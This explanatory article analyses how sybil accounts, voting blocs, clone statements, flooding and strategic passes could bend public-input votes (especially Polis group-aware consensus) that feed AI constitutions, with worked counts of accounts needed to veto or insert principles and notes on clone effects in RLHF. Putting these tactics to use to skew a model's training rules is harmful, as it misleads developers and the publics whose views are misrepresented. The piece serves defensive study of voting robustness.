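# Strategic manipulation and fake accounts in the voting rules used for public input on AI behaviour

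## What is being voted on, and who might want to bend the result?

Public input on AI behaviour is the practice of asking members of the public to propose, rate or vote on the rules that an AI system should follow. Since 2023, AI developers and their partners have run several such consultations. Each one needs an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's votes into one result, such as a list of adopted statements. The aggregation rules in use differ a good deal, including in how easily a small organised group can manipulate them and in how they treat an honest minority. These two differences are connected because a rule that gives every small group a say also gives one to dishonest groups.

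Participants usually vote on short sentences about conduct, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". These sentences matter because developers can train a model on them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with a method called Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles, the constitution. A grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from those choices. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Someone who changes a line in such a document may change the answers every user gets.

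### The 2023 experiment

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one such process in 2023, from recruiting participants to training a model. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. Screening questions kept out people who had not recently read or talked about generative AI, because the task had confused unscreened participants in the pilots.

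The participants used Polis, an open-source platform that shows one short statement at a time and lets each person agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples and asked everyone to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not meet, which left 275.

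Polis then sorted the voters into two opinion groups by how similarly they had voted. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated probabilities of agreement within each group, so a statement needs support in both to rank highly. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles.

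Anthropic trained one model on this public constitution and an otherwise identical one on its own 58 principles. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. The votes of about a thousand people had therefore made a modest but measurable difference to a model. The convener, which is the organisation that runs an input process, invites people and moderates statements, also made a difference. Its moderation alone removed about three quarters of what participants wrote.

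### The rules that other processes used

OpenAI funded ten teams to try out democratic methods, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what they built. The Inclusive.AI team gave people voting tokens to spread over many statements. Its project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, describes an experiment with 235 users that compared ranked voting with quadratic voting, where casting v votes on one item uses v² credits. The experiment also compared an equal distribution of tokens with an unequal 20/80 one.

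The Generative Social Choice team produced a slate, a fixed number of statements chosen so that each large enough group of participants gets its share of them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) class the team's output as proportionally representative in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*.

A third grantee, Energize.AI, built the Aligned platform, which looks for guidelines with strong support across polarised groups. OpenAI describes the platform's method as a "community notes" algorithm, after the system that the social network X uses to decide which user-written corrections to display. Such algorithms use a bridging score, which rewards support from people who usually disagree with each other. *Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 680 participants arrived at 30 guidelines with 93% overall support.

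OpenAI's later work relied less on voting. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses per prompt, for 5 to 20 prompts. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI decided which to adopt in an internal review. An attacker who controlled the whole survey would still have had to get their changes through that review.

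In the same study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to +10 and added criteria of their own, which no other participant saw. In the full version of the data, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 therefore has the same weight as one that sixteen people rated +5 on average, since the fourth root of sixteen is two. For each prompt, a shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, and it often reflects the dominant views among participants. Hitzig and colleagues offer both versions as research data, not as a binding result.

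### Who might attack, and how

Campaigns, companies and governments would have a motive to bend the result, because they already spend money on similar questions elsewhere and a rule in a model's constitution would be worth something to them. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, disagreements between the public and the Model Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. One participant in the 2023 experiment proposed that AI should not learn the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

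A *sybil* is a fake or duplicate account controlled by an outsider or an existing participant. A *bloc* is a group of real people who agree beforehand how to vote. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on deliberative polling, separates the two in its simulated attacks. It assumes that nobody votes twice. The attacking coalition makes up at most a quarter of the members and controls only what those members write, where they point their links and when they act. The distinction matters because a perfect identity check would remove every sybil but no members of a bloc.

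A *strategic vote* misstates the voter's view to get a better result. For example, someone who quite likes a rival statement might vote against it to free a place on a short list. A voter can do this alone. A *clone statement* has nearly the same meaning as one already submitted.

Duplicate participants and cloned statements also arise without any intent to manipulate. Polis recognises a participant by a browser cookie (Gelauff 2026, *It Takes Three to Converse*), so a person who clears cookies and returns may count as two. Participants who have seen only some of the statements will often submit an idea that somebody else has already contributed.

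An attacker may want to get a statement adopted (*insertion*), keep one out (*veto*), or decide most of the result (*takeover*). The same rule can make one of these much harder than another. For example, a rule that requires everyone's agreement makes insertion hard but a veto easy.

### Mobilisation and manipulation

Suppose a trade union sends its members a link to an open consultation and 500 of them vote. They change the result without cheating. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, defends this kind of turnout in *Gaming Polis*. It says extremism "isn't gaming the system" and a crowd from one opinion camp is "extremely valuable", because the convener may know less than it thinks about what these people feel and how their views compare with those of other populations. The people themselves may also never have met other opinions. It adds that many real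 ways of gaming Polis would be trivial to detect in the data, but it declines to describe them at length to avoid speeding up an arms race, which also makes the claim hard for outsiders to test.

The defence is convincing when the purpose is to map opinion, since more voters from one camp give a better picture of that camp. It is less convincing when a convener counts the voters on each side and presents the totals as the will of a population. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wanted a representative sample of US adults. Five hundred extra volunteers from one union would have skewed it, however sincere they were, and recruiting through a survey company was a way to avoid that.

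Turnout becomes manipulation when one person votes as several, or when people vote against their own views to get a better result. Both are hard to see in a table of votes. If the union recommends an answer to each statement, its 500 members will produce nearly identical rows, as 500 bots would. Some members will agree with every recommendation, some will follow the recommendations out of loyalty, and a few may vote for things they dislike.

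A sudden burst of responses doesn't prove that accounts are fake either. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection belonged to Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for. It drew 33,547 participants, and 26% of the responses came in the first 24 hours. A convener who saw that burst without knowing that the movement had asked its own supporters to take part might well suspect bots.

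### Has anyone attacked an AI process?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an organised attack on a public-input process about AI behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI mention none in their accounts of the processes above. This is weak evidence of safety, because the full public constitution from the 2023 experiment was used to train a research model, which gave an attacker less to gain than a vote on the rules of a product would have. There was still something to gain, since Anthropic said when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution.

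Conveners also clean their data without always explaining what they found. Anthropic removed "invalid participants" before its analysis, a label that could cover careless survey takers as well as fakes. The raw data had 1,094 people in its opinion groups (708 and 386), while the reported sample had 1,002. Gelauff, who gathered 271 Polis conversations on various subjects, excluded two over concerns about the integrity of the votes, without naming them or saying what was wrong.

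So far, researchers have supplied warnings and simulations. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) names sybil attacks as a security problem for democratic alignment. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated a process in which citizens contribute to an AI constitution and a deliberative body decides on revisions. The constitution stayed stable when 50% of the citizens were bad actors, provided that well-intentioned people held 75% of the seats in the deciding body. The result depends heavily on that condition, so an attacker would do better to target those seats.

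Anthis and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, studied a process with no ballot, in which AI agents argue on people's behalf and another AI system writes the policy. Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, a persona gained influence by telling its agent to write longer messages or to cooperate less. In a separate experiment with 746 people, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

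### A worked example

The number of fake accounts an attack needs is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose 100 honest participants are split into a camp of 60 and a camp of 40. The 60 want the AI to put the common good above individual preferences, and the 40 want it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both positions come from statements that failed in the 2023 experiment because they lacked agreement across its opinion groups. All 100 participants want the AI to be honest. An attacker then adds k accounts that all vote the same way.

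Under simple majority, a statement passes if it gets more votes for than against. With no attacker, honesty passes by 100 to 0, the common good passes by 60 to 40, and liberty fails by 40 to 60. If Y honest participants favour a statement and N oppose it, an attacker with k accounts can get it adopted if Y + k > N, and can block it if N + k ≥ Y. Blocking a statement therefore takes as many accounts as the margin among honest participants, and getting one adopted takes one more than the margin.

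| Attacker's aim | Accounts needed | Resulting vote |
|---|---|---|
| Block the common-good statement | 20 | 60 to 60 |
| Adopt the liberty statement | 21 | 61 to 60 |
| Block the honesty statement | 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Adopt a statement that all 100 oppose | 101 | 101 to 100 |

With 21 accounts, about 17% of the enlarged pool, the attacker can pass or block any statement on which the camps oppose each other. Whether that amounts to a takeover depends on how many statements divide them. Few did in the 2023 experiment. At the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75% of the votes, which would take 75 accounts to overturn in a pool of 100. The number of accounts needed also grows with the pool. If 1,000 people had the same 60/40 split, the attacker would need 201 accounts to get the liberty statement through.

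A bloc inside the pool needs fewer people, because each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two. If eleven members of the larger camp voted for liberty against their own view, perhaps in exchange for favours on another statement, liberty would win by 51 to 49.

The 40 do badly under this rule even when nobody cheats, because they lose every statement on which the camps disagree. The Collective Dialogues team, another of OpenAI's grantees, saw this happen. Each of its sessions included a few people who strongly objected to stopping AI assistants from answering certain questions, and OpenAI reports that majority voting led to outcomes they strongly disagreed with. Group-aware consensus would let the 40 hold a statement back if Polis recognised them as an opinion group. An attacker whose accounts formed their own group could do the same.

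## How far can a small group move a Polis result?

The way Polis forms its opinion groups affects both whether the camp of 40 can hold a statement back and how many accounts an attack needs. Group-aware consensus (GAC) gives each group equal weight whatever its size, so a few accounts in a small group can affect the result more than many accounts in a large one.

### From votes to opinion groups

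*Polis* (2021), by the system's makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describes a calculation that starts from a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, though Gelauff notes exceptions for people who answered every statement available to them and for very small conversations.

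The makers chose the seven-vote minimum from experience, to stop people with few votes from piling up in the middle of the map. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in about four minutes, so an attacker could reach the minimum in roughly one minute. Many honest people fall short of it, since a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session.

Polis then reduces the table to a map that places each participant along two axes. It finds these axes with principal component analysis. The first is the direction along which participants differ most, and the second is at right angles to it. The map leaves out a lot of detail. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the first axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22% of the variation in the votes, while the second captured 6.2%.

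Filling empty cells with averages would keep people who cast few votes near the centre, so Polis moves them outwards by multiplying their position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. In a conversation with 275 statements, someone who voted on seven has their position multiplied by about 6.3.

Polis then groups the points on the map using k-means. This method starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters this way, then combines them into two to five opinion groups.

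Polis chooses the number of groups, K, by computing a silhouette coefficient for each option, which measures how close points lie to their own group compared with the nearest other group. It adopts a new K only after that value has scored best four times in a row, which keeps the number of groups from switching back and forth.

Polis repeats the calculation as votes arrive, starting each round from the axes, centres and group count of the previous one. This saves computing time, but can make the final groups depend on the order in which people voted.

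### The consensus score

Once the groups exist, Polis can compute the GAC of each statement s:

GAC(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P_K(s)

Here P₁(s) is the estimated probability that a member of group 1 agrees with the statement, and likewise for the other groups. The simplest estimate divides the group's agreements with the statement by the votes its members cast on it. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. Small and colleagues add 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes, so the estimate is one half before anyone votes.

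The cut-off of 0.723 in the Anthropic experiment was the score at which Huang and colleagues had enough ideas; nobody had set it in advance. The median statement scored 0.70 and the average was 0.64, so the cut-off fell in a part of the ranking where modest changes could affect which statements passed.

With two groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach 0.723, or more in one group to make up for less in the other. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score tends to favour an option with 70–80% support in every group over one that a few large groups push through. That level of support would not have been enough for Anthropic's list, since two groups at 80% give a score of only 0.64.

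### Eight accounts to block, 78 to insert

Suppose Polis has split the same 100 honest participants into two groups, with the camp of 60 in one and the camp of 40 in the other. We assume that everyone votes on every statement and, for now, that the groups stay fixed. A statement supported by 57 people in the larger camp (95%) and 36 in the smaller (90%) scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

An attacker now adds eight accounts that join the smaller group and disagree. Support there falls to 36 out of 48, or 75%, and the score drops to 0.713. Seven accounts would have left the score at 0.728, just above the threshold. Pushing it below the threshold through the larger group would take eleven accounts. A bloc of only six members of the smaller group could do the same by switching from agreeing to disagreeing.

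Another statement has the support of 95% of the larger group but only 30% of the smaller one, and scores 0.285. To raise the score to 0.723, the attacker needs to add 78 supporters to the smaller group, almost twice the group's original size.

The difference arises because a score of 0.723 requires a lopsided vote. If the larger camp is at 95%, the smaller camp needs about 3.2 supporters for every non-supporter. The first statement's 36 supporters can therefore outweigh eleven non-supporters but not twelve, and there were already four. The second statement has 28 non-supporters in the smaller camp, so it would need 90 supporters there, but it has only 12.

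| Attack | Simple majority | GAC, plain shares | GAC, with the added 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the statement with 95% and 90% support | 86 accounts | 8 | 6 |
| Adopt the statement with 95% and 30% support | none, it passes 69 to 31 | 78 | 86 |

Multiplying across groups therefore makes it easy to veto a statement and hard to insert one. Polis's makers intended the veto. According to the Computational Democracy Project, even one small group united against a statement should be able to keep that statement's score down when all the other groups support it. This protects the 40 from a statement that most of them don't want but a majority vote would have imposed on them.

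The protection is weaker for a minority that Polis doesn't recognise as a group. If ten members of the larger camp oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the score is 0.833 and the statement passes. If ten honest opponents are in the smaller camp instead, the score is 0.75 when everyone in the larger camp supports the statement and 0.713 when 95% of them do. Both real dissenters and fake accounts therefore have more influence when they belong to a small group.

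Adding participants gives less protection under GAC than under simple majority, because the number of accounts needed under GAC grows with the number of votes a statement receives within the group. In the Anthropic experiment, each statement received at most about 139 votes on average. The smaller of the two groups held roughly a third of the people, so it would have supplied about 49 of those votes. With the same 95% and 90% support, nine accounts could have blocked a typical statement in a process with a thousand participants.

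Those accounts would first have had to reach the statement. Polis chooses which statement a person sees next, so an account may need to vote on many others before the target appears. It can keep voting until then because Polis sets no limit on votes per person.

### A third group that rejects everything

Suppose instead that an attacker adds ten accounts that disagree with every statement to the pool of 100. If Polis puts them in the smaller group, the score of the statement with 95% and 90% support falls to 0.684. If it puts them in the larger group, the statement still passes, at 0.733. If the ten accounts form a third group, agreement in that group is zero, and so is every statement's score. When 1 is added to the agreements and 2 to the votes, as Polis's makers do, the third group's estimated agreement is 1/12, and no statement can score above 0.083.

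Ten such accounts would stand out on the map because most people agree with most statements. Across Gelauff's conversations, 82% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. In a pool of 100 where the members of each camp vote much alike, the accounts would probably form a third distinct clump alongside the two camps, and the silhouette coefficient would be highest for three groups. Among a thousand participants, ten accounts would affect the axes and centres less and might end up inside an existing group. Neither Small and colleagues nor Gelauff measured how many accounts it takes to form a separate group.

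The damage depends on how the convener uses the scores. If all ten accounts reject every statement, they divide every score by the same number. With a fixed pass mark of 0.723, the list would then be empty. Anthropic worked down a ranking instead, and the order would stay the same, so its list of 95 ideas wouldn't change.

An attacker could do much better against a ranking by being more selective. If the ten accounts agree with a few favourites and reject the rest, the third group multiplies the favourites' scores by 11/12 and all other scores by 1/12. The divisive statement, with 95% and 30% support, then scores 0.27, while the one with 95% and 90% support scores 0.07. Any favourite that scored above 0.091 among the honest voters would outrank every statement that the accounts reject. If the list has a fixed length, pushing other statements off it makes room for the favourites, so ten accounts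 with their own group could come close to a takeover. An attacker who joins an existing group would need many more accounts to insert a statement.

Fake accounts might also cause Polis to merge the honest groups. Suppose the accounts vote so differently from everyone else that Polis reports just two groups, the accounts and the 100 honest people. The divisive statement has 69 supporters among the 100. If the accounts agree with it too, it scores 0.69 instead of 0.285, and the 40 lose most of their protection even though none of them changed a vote. The arithmetic allows this, but nobody has reported it from a real conversation. Still, Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a count, so two groups is the usual result.

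### Getting accounts into the right group

The eight-account veto works only if Polis places the accounts in the smaller group. The obvious way to achieve this is for the accounts to vote as that group does on the statements that divide the two groups, and then disagree with the target statement. One unusual vote among many barely changes their position. The outward scaling also helps, because an account with few votes can still land well away from the centre. However, Small and colleagues found a bug that weakened this scaling when moderators had removed many statements.

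An attacker may even be able to watch where Polis places them. Conveners can choose to show participants the map, with their own position, the outlines of the groups and the statements that set each group apart. The map helps honest people understand the disagreement, but an attacker can also use it to decide how to vote and to check whether the last few votes have worked. A convener can switch the map off until voting closes, but participants then lose the feedback that Polis was partly designed to give.

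Imitation can fail because the centres move as other people vote, and an account near a boundary can end up in the other group by the time voting closes. If all eight accounts ended up in the larger group, the statement would score 0.754 and the attack would fail. Voting on more of the divisive statements makes this less likely.

Audrey Tang, who promoted Polis as Taiwan's digital minister, is more optimistic. Tang says that if 5,000 people join and all vote the same way, their cluster covers no more area on the map and they count as one point. In another conversation, Tang called the algorithm "essentially clone proof" because it doesn't count heads.

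This is right about the size of whole groups. If the larger camp grew from 60 people to 6,000 and 95% of them still supported the first statement, its score would stay at 0.855. Within a group, however, the number of accounts matters. Eight identical accounts take up a single point on the map but still cut the score from 0.855 to 0.713. Numbers also affect the map, since principal component analysis finds the largest differences across all rows. In a conversation with 1,000 honest participants, 5,000 identical rows would strongly influence the axes. Tang's argument therefore applies to the area a cluster covers, and much less to the score that Anthropic used to choose its principles.

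### Checking the groups afterwards

Gelauff's study of 119 Polis conversations suggests that a convener who suspects an attack would find it hard to check whether removing the doubtful accounts changes the result. The exported data contain the votes and the final groups but not the intermediate rounds of grouping, and each round depends on the one before. Gelauff could not meaningfully recover the reported groups from the exports and found several bugs in the code.

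Gelauff also recomputed the number of groups from the final votes, dropping the history but keeping the software's other settings. The new count matched the reported one in 70 of the 112 conversations where the comparison was possible, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Random starting points were not the main reason for the differences, since six different starts produced identical results in 97.8% of cases in a separate test. Gelauff regards the recomputed groups as different from the originals, but not more correct.

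A statement's GAC score depends heavily on the number of groups. A statement with 90% agreement in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups, 0.73 if there are three and 0.66 if there are four. With a pass mark of 0.723, it would pass with two or three groups but fail with four. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

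The result can also depend on the software version. *Per-discrepancy test infrastructure*, by the Polis developer jucor (2026), documents differences between the older code and a Python version of the same calculation. The two found different numbers of groups, partly because the Python version used a different threshold for including participants and lacked the rule that a new number of groups must score best four times in a row before it is adopted.

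If a convener audits a result by deleting eight accounts and recomputing the groups, and gets a different list, the accounts or the missing history may have caused the change. To isolate the effect of the accounts, the convener would have to recompute the groups with and without them, using the same method each time, and compare the two recomputed results.

Gelauff recommends that conveners clean the data after voting closes and run their own analysis on the complete set. The result would then no longer depend on the order of votes, and outsiders could repeat the calculation if the convener published the data and code, as Huang and colleagues did. The veto would be no harder to carry out, because eight accounts in the smaller group lower the score by the same amount whenever it is calculated.

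The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, trusts detection to deal with manipulation. It claims that many attacks would be trivial to spot in the data and says that gaming is not a concern for most organisations. It invites large organisations with serious worries to get in touch about botnets and targeted attacks, and mentions stricter authorisation, cloud systems and extra analysis steps as possible responses.

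The claim is plausible for crude attacks. Nine out of ten participants in Gelauff's data disagreed with no more than half of the statements they voted on, so a convener could find ten accounts that reject everything by sorting a spreadsheet of participants by share of disagree votes.

The eight imitators would be much harder to find. They vote like ordinary members of the smaller camp except on one statement, where they raise the number who disagree from four out of 40 to twelve out of 48. It is not unusual for a quarter of a group to oppose a statement. If the accounts also vary their other votes a little and arrive at different times, the vote table offers no clear way to tell them from eight honest people who dislike the statement. The convener would need outside evidence of who the participants are, and by default Polis identifies them only by a browser cookie.

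## What can be done by writing statements rather than voting?

An attacker on Polis can also manipulate the list of statements, because participants write most of it. This takes few people, since only 15.8% of the participants in Gelauff's conversations submitted a statement. Everyone else voted on what those participants and the convener had written.

### Flooding the list

Participants have limited time, so extra statements take votes away from the others. Gelauff estimates that 10% more statements bring only about 2% more votes per participant. At that rate, doubling the number of statements raises the votes per participant by 14% and cuts the votes per statement by 43%. The estimate comes from comparing different conversations, so the effect of flooding any one conversation with statements could be larger or smaller.

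When a statement receives fewer votes, an attacker needs fewer accounts to veto it. If the list of statements in the Anthropic experiment had been twice as long, a typical statement would have received about 28 votes from the smaller opinion group instead of 49, and an attacker could have blocked it with six accounts instead of nine.

The convener's moderation setting determines whether moderators or participants have to sort through a flood of statements. Under strict moderation, participants see a statement only after the convener accepts it, so moderators do the sorting. Under permissive moderation, a statement appears at once and the convener can remove it later. Participants in Gelauff's data cast about 161,000 votes on statements that conveners later rejected, and Polis ignores those votes when it forms the opinion groups. Language models make flooding easy because they can write hundreds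 of different statements in minutes, and they already write notes for Community Notes on X.

### Burying a statement with early votes

Polis draws the next statement for each participant at random, but some statements have a better chance than others. Gelauff reconstructed the weights from the source code. Let A and P be the numbers of agreements and passes a statement has received, S its total number of votes, and E its distance from the centre of the opinion map. Then:

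p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

The E term gives higher priority to statements that separate the groups. The last term gives higher priority to new statements, falling from 9 before anyone votes to 5 after five votes and close to 1 after forty. The table shows the resulting priorities when E is zero for every statement.

| Votes so far | 1 − p | a | Priority |
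|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.06 |
| Five agreements | 6/7 | 6/7 | 13.49 |
| Five disagreements | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0.37 |
| Five passes | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0.01 |

After five votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 36 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with, and 1,296 times the weight of one that everyone passed on. A pass lowers the weight more than a disagreement does because it reduces both a and 1 − p.

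A statement with five passes may rarely be shown again. Suppose the other 274 statements in a conversation each have 40 votes, of which 80% are agreements and 10% are passes. Each then has a priority of about 0.51, and the statement with five passes is drawn about once in 13,000 times. In a process the size of Anthropic's, with 38,252 votes, it would get about three more votes, too few to outweigh the five passes.

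To do this on purpose, an attacker needs accounts that reach a rival's statement before honest voters do. An account that has already voted on everything else will get the new statement next. Voting on 274 statements takes about 40 minutes at the median participant's pace. The attacker does better to pass than to disagree, because both lower the GAC score equally but a pass looks like honest uncertainty.

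Honest voters can bury a statement in the same way. If only one person in ten has a view on it and the rest pass, there is a 59% chance that the first five voters all pass. Agora Citizen Network, in *What we think about Polis*, warns that the method could filter out expert opinions written in technical language. Agora runs a competing platform, but the formula supports its point. A statement about screen readers, for example, could matter a great deal to blind users and still disappear because most people don't know how to judge it.

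The attack has not always been possible. According to Gelauff, Polis gave all statements equal weight until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. During those periods, early passes had no effect on how many people saw a statement. The Anthropic experiment ran in 2023, when Polis weighted statements unequally, although it used a modified version of Polis.

### Statements written to fail

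Polis assumes that people agree with the statements they write, so it records their agreement automatically instead of asking them to vote. Gelauff tested this assumption by predicting authors' views from their votes on earlier statements. Of the 6,980 statements with enough data, 1,289 (18.5%) were ones their authors were predicted to disagree with. Many of these may be prediction errors, but some authors may have wanted to see how others would react to a view they didn't hold.

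An attacker could also sabotage a rival's idea by submitting a clumsy or extreme version of it first. Participants would vote that version down, and a moderator might then remove the better version as a duplicate. The attacker would appear in the data as a supporter of the idea. There appears to be no documented case of this, and it would be hard to distinguish from a sincere but badly written statement.

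### Bundles and vague wording

A participant can only accept or reject a statement as a whole, so an author can attach a contested demand to a popular one. In the worked example, everyone wants honesty and 40 of the 100 participants support liberty. Suppose one of those 40 submits "The AI should be honest and put individual liberty first", and all 40 accept it. Under simple majority, the statement passes by 51 to 49 if eleven of the other 60 accept it for the sake of honesty. Under GAC, 44 of the 60 would have to accept it for it to reach Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723.

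One principle in Anthropic's public constitution has this form, whatever its author intended. It favours openness and honesty, and also a willingness to answer whatever the user asks "without filter". Few people object to honesty, but many might object to an unfiltered chatbot, and the votes don't show which half people were agreeing to. The standard Polis form is for "a stand-alone idea" of at most 140 characters, which still leaves room for two short demands.

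Vague statements also do well when a rule rewards agreement across groups, because people can read different things into them. The public constitution favours the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "least scary". During training, the grader model has to apply one reading of these phrases. When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's own principles wrote the story. Participants who didn't want a scary AI may have been thinking of threats rather than fiction.

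Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. An attacker could exploit this by testing different wordings on a public model, then submitting one that sounds harmless but produces the behaviour the attacker wants. This might fail because the developer's grader could interpret the wording differently from the public model.

### Clone statements

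The effect of a clone statement depends on the aggregation rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the example of a group choosing where to eat. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

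In the strict sense, two options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule has *independence of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes which of the other options wins, or whether the winner comes from the set of clones. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced this criterion in 1987. A rule that picks the option with the most first-place votes fails the criterion, as the restaurant example shows. Instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, satisfies it. So do Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, which both use the majorities between each pair of options.

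The Borda count fails badly. It gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. If the 60 and the 40 from the worked example rank only the common-good and liberty statements, the common good wins by 60 points to 40. Now suppose a liberty supporter submits a slightly worse copy of the liberty statement, and everyone ranks it just below the original:

| Ranking | Common good | Liberty | Copy of liberty |
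|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters: common good, liberty, copy | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 voters: liberty, copy, common good | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

The 40 now win without any extra votes. Under simple majority, they would have needed 21 fake accounts. This works only if voters can tell that the copy is worse. If they had ranked the two versions in random order, each version would have received about 90 points and the common good would still have won.

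Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training AI, behaves much like a Borda count. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score responses. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard version ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others. If a response usually beats descriptions of food, adding more descriptions of food therefore raises its ranking.

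Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies can substantially change the rewards learned by the standard method. They also tested this on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance received the highest average reward at first, but after they added near-copies to the data, descriptions of art received the highest.

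Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other, so a copy shares its weight with the original. In one example, a response has a weight of 0.375, and adding a near-copy brings the combined weight of the two to 0.42. The researchers prove that a close enough copy has almost no effect on the rewards under this method, and in the Paris test the rewards barely changed.

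The proof assumes that people value similar texts similarly. That may be reasonable for descriptions of Paris, but "The AI should be obedient" and "The AI should not be obedient" differ by only one word and mean opposite things. A convener who used this method on statements would need a similarity measure that distinguishes between them. An attacker would look for ways to reword a statement so that the measure scores the copy as a new idea.

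### When the copies are not exact

Similar options rarely meet the strict definition of clones, which requires every voter to rank them next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found no perfect clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often put up several candidates. With four or more options, a near-clone can change the result under instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, even if almost every voter ranks the two options together. Results from real votes, including rankings of group statements written by an AI system, were more reassuring, because removing one of two options changed the outcome less often the closer they were to being clones.

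Independence of clones also does not determine which clone wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give an example in which instant runoff elects one of two clones although nine of the twelve voters prefer the other. This can matter for a constitution, because one version might contain an exception that the other lacks. Berker and colleagues point out that adding a near-duplicate is especially easy when people vote on drafts of guiding principles.

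Polis doesn't ask for rankings, and its group-aware consensus (GAC) measure scores each statement separately, so a clone doesn't split the vote. A clone can still take a place on a fixed-length list, which proportional slate rules handle differently. Clones can also change the opinion groups, since ten versions of a divisive statement add ten columns to the table Polis uses to draw its map. Gelauff reports that in initial simulations the groups could change quite a bit once the calculation accounted for which statements derived from others.

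An attacker could use this to split a minority between groups. Suppose 100 participants form a camp of 60 and a camp of 40, and ten statements about swearing cause Polis to divide them instead into two groups of 50, each with 30 people from the larger camp and 20 from the smaller. A statement supported by 57 people in the larger camp and 12 in the smaller scored 0.285 when each camp was its own group. If its supporters are spread evenly over the new groups, it scores 0.48, although nobody has changed their vote on it.

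### How the Anthropic experiment dealt with this

Huang and colleagues say that requiring participants to cast 30 votes before submitting a statement reduced duplicates and nonsense. An attacker would also have needed about four minutes per account to meet the requirement, which slows mass submissions but doesn't stop a patient attacker.

The organisers set their moderation criteria in advance, drawing on existing guidelines for Polis. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so.

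After the vote, three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. They did this because Constitutional AI repeatedly samples principles from the list during training, so repeating an idea would have given it extra weight. If one of 75 principles appeared ten times, the list would have 84 entries, and training would draw that principle about 12% of the time instead of 1.3%.

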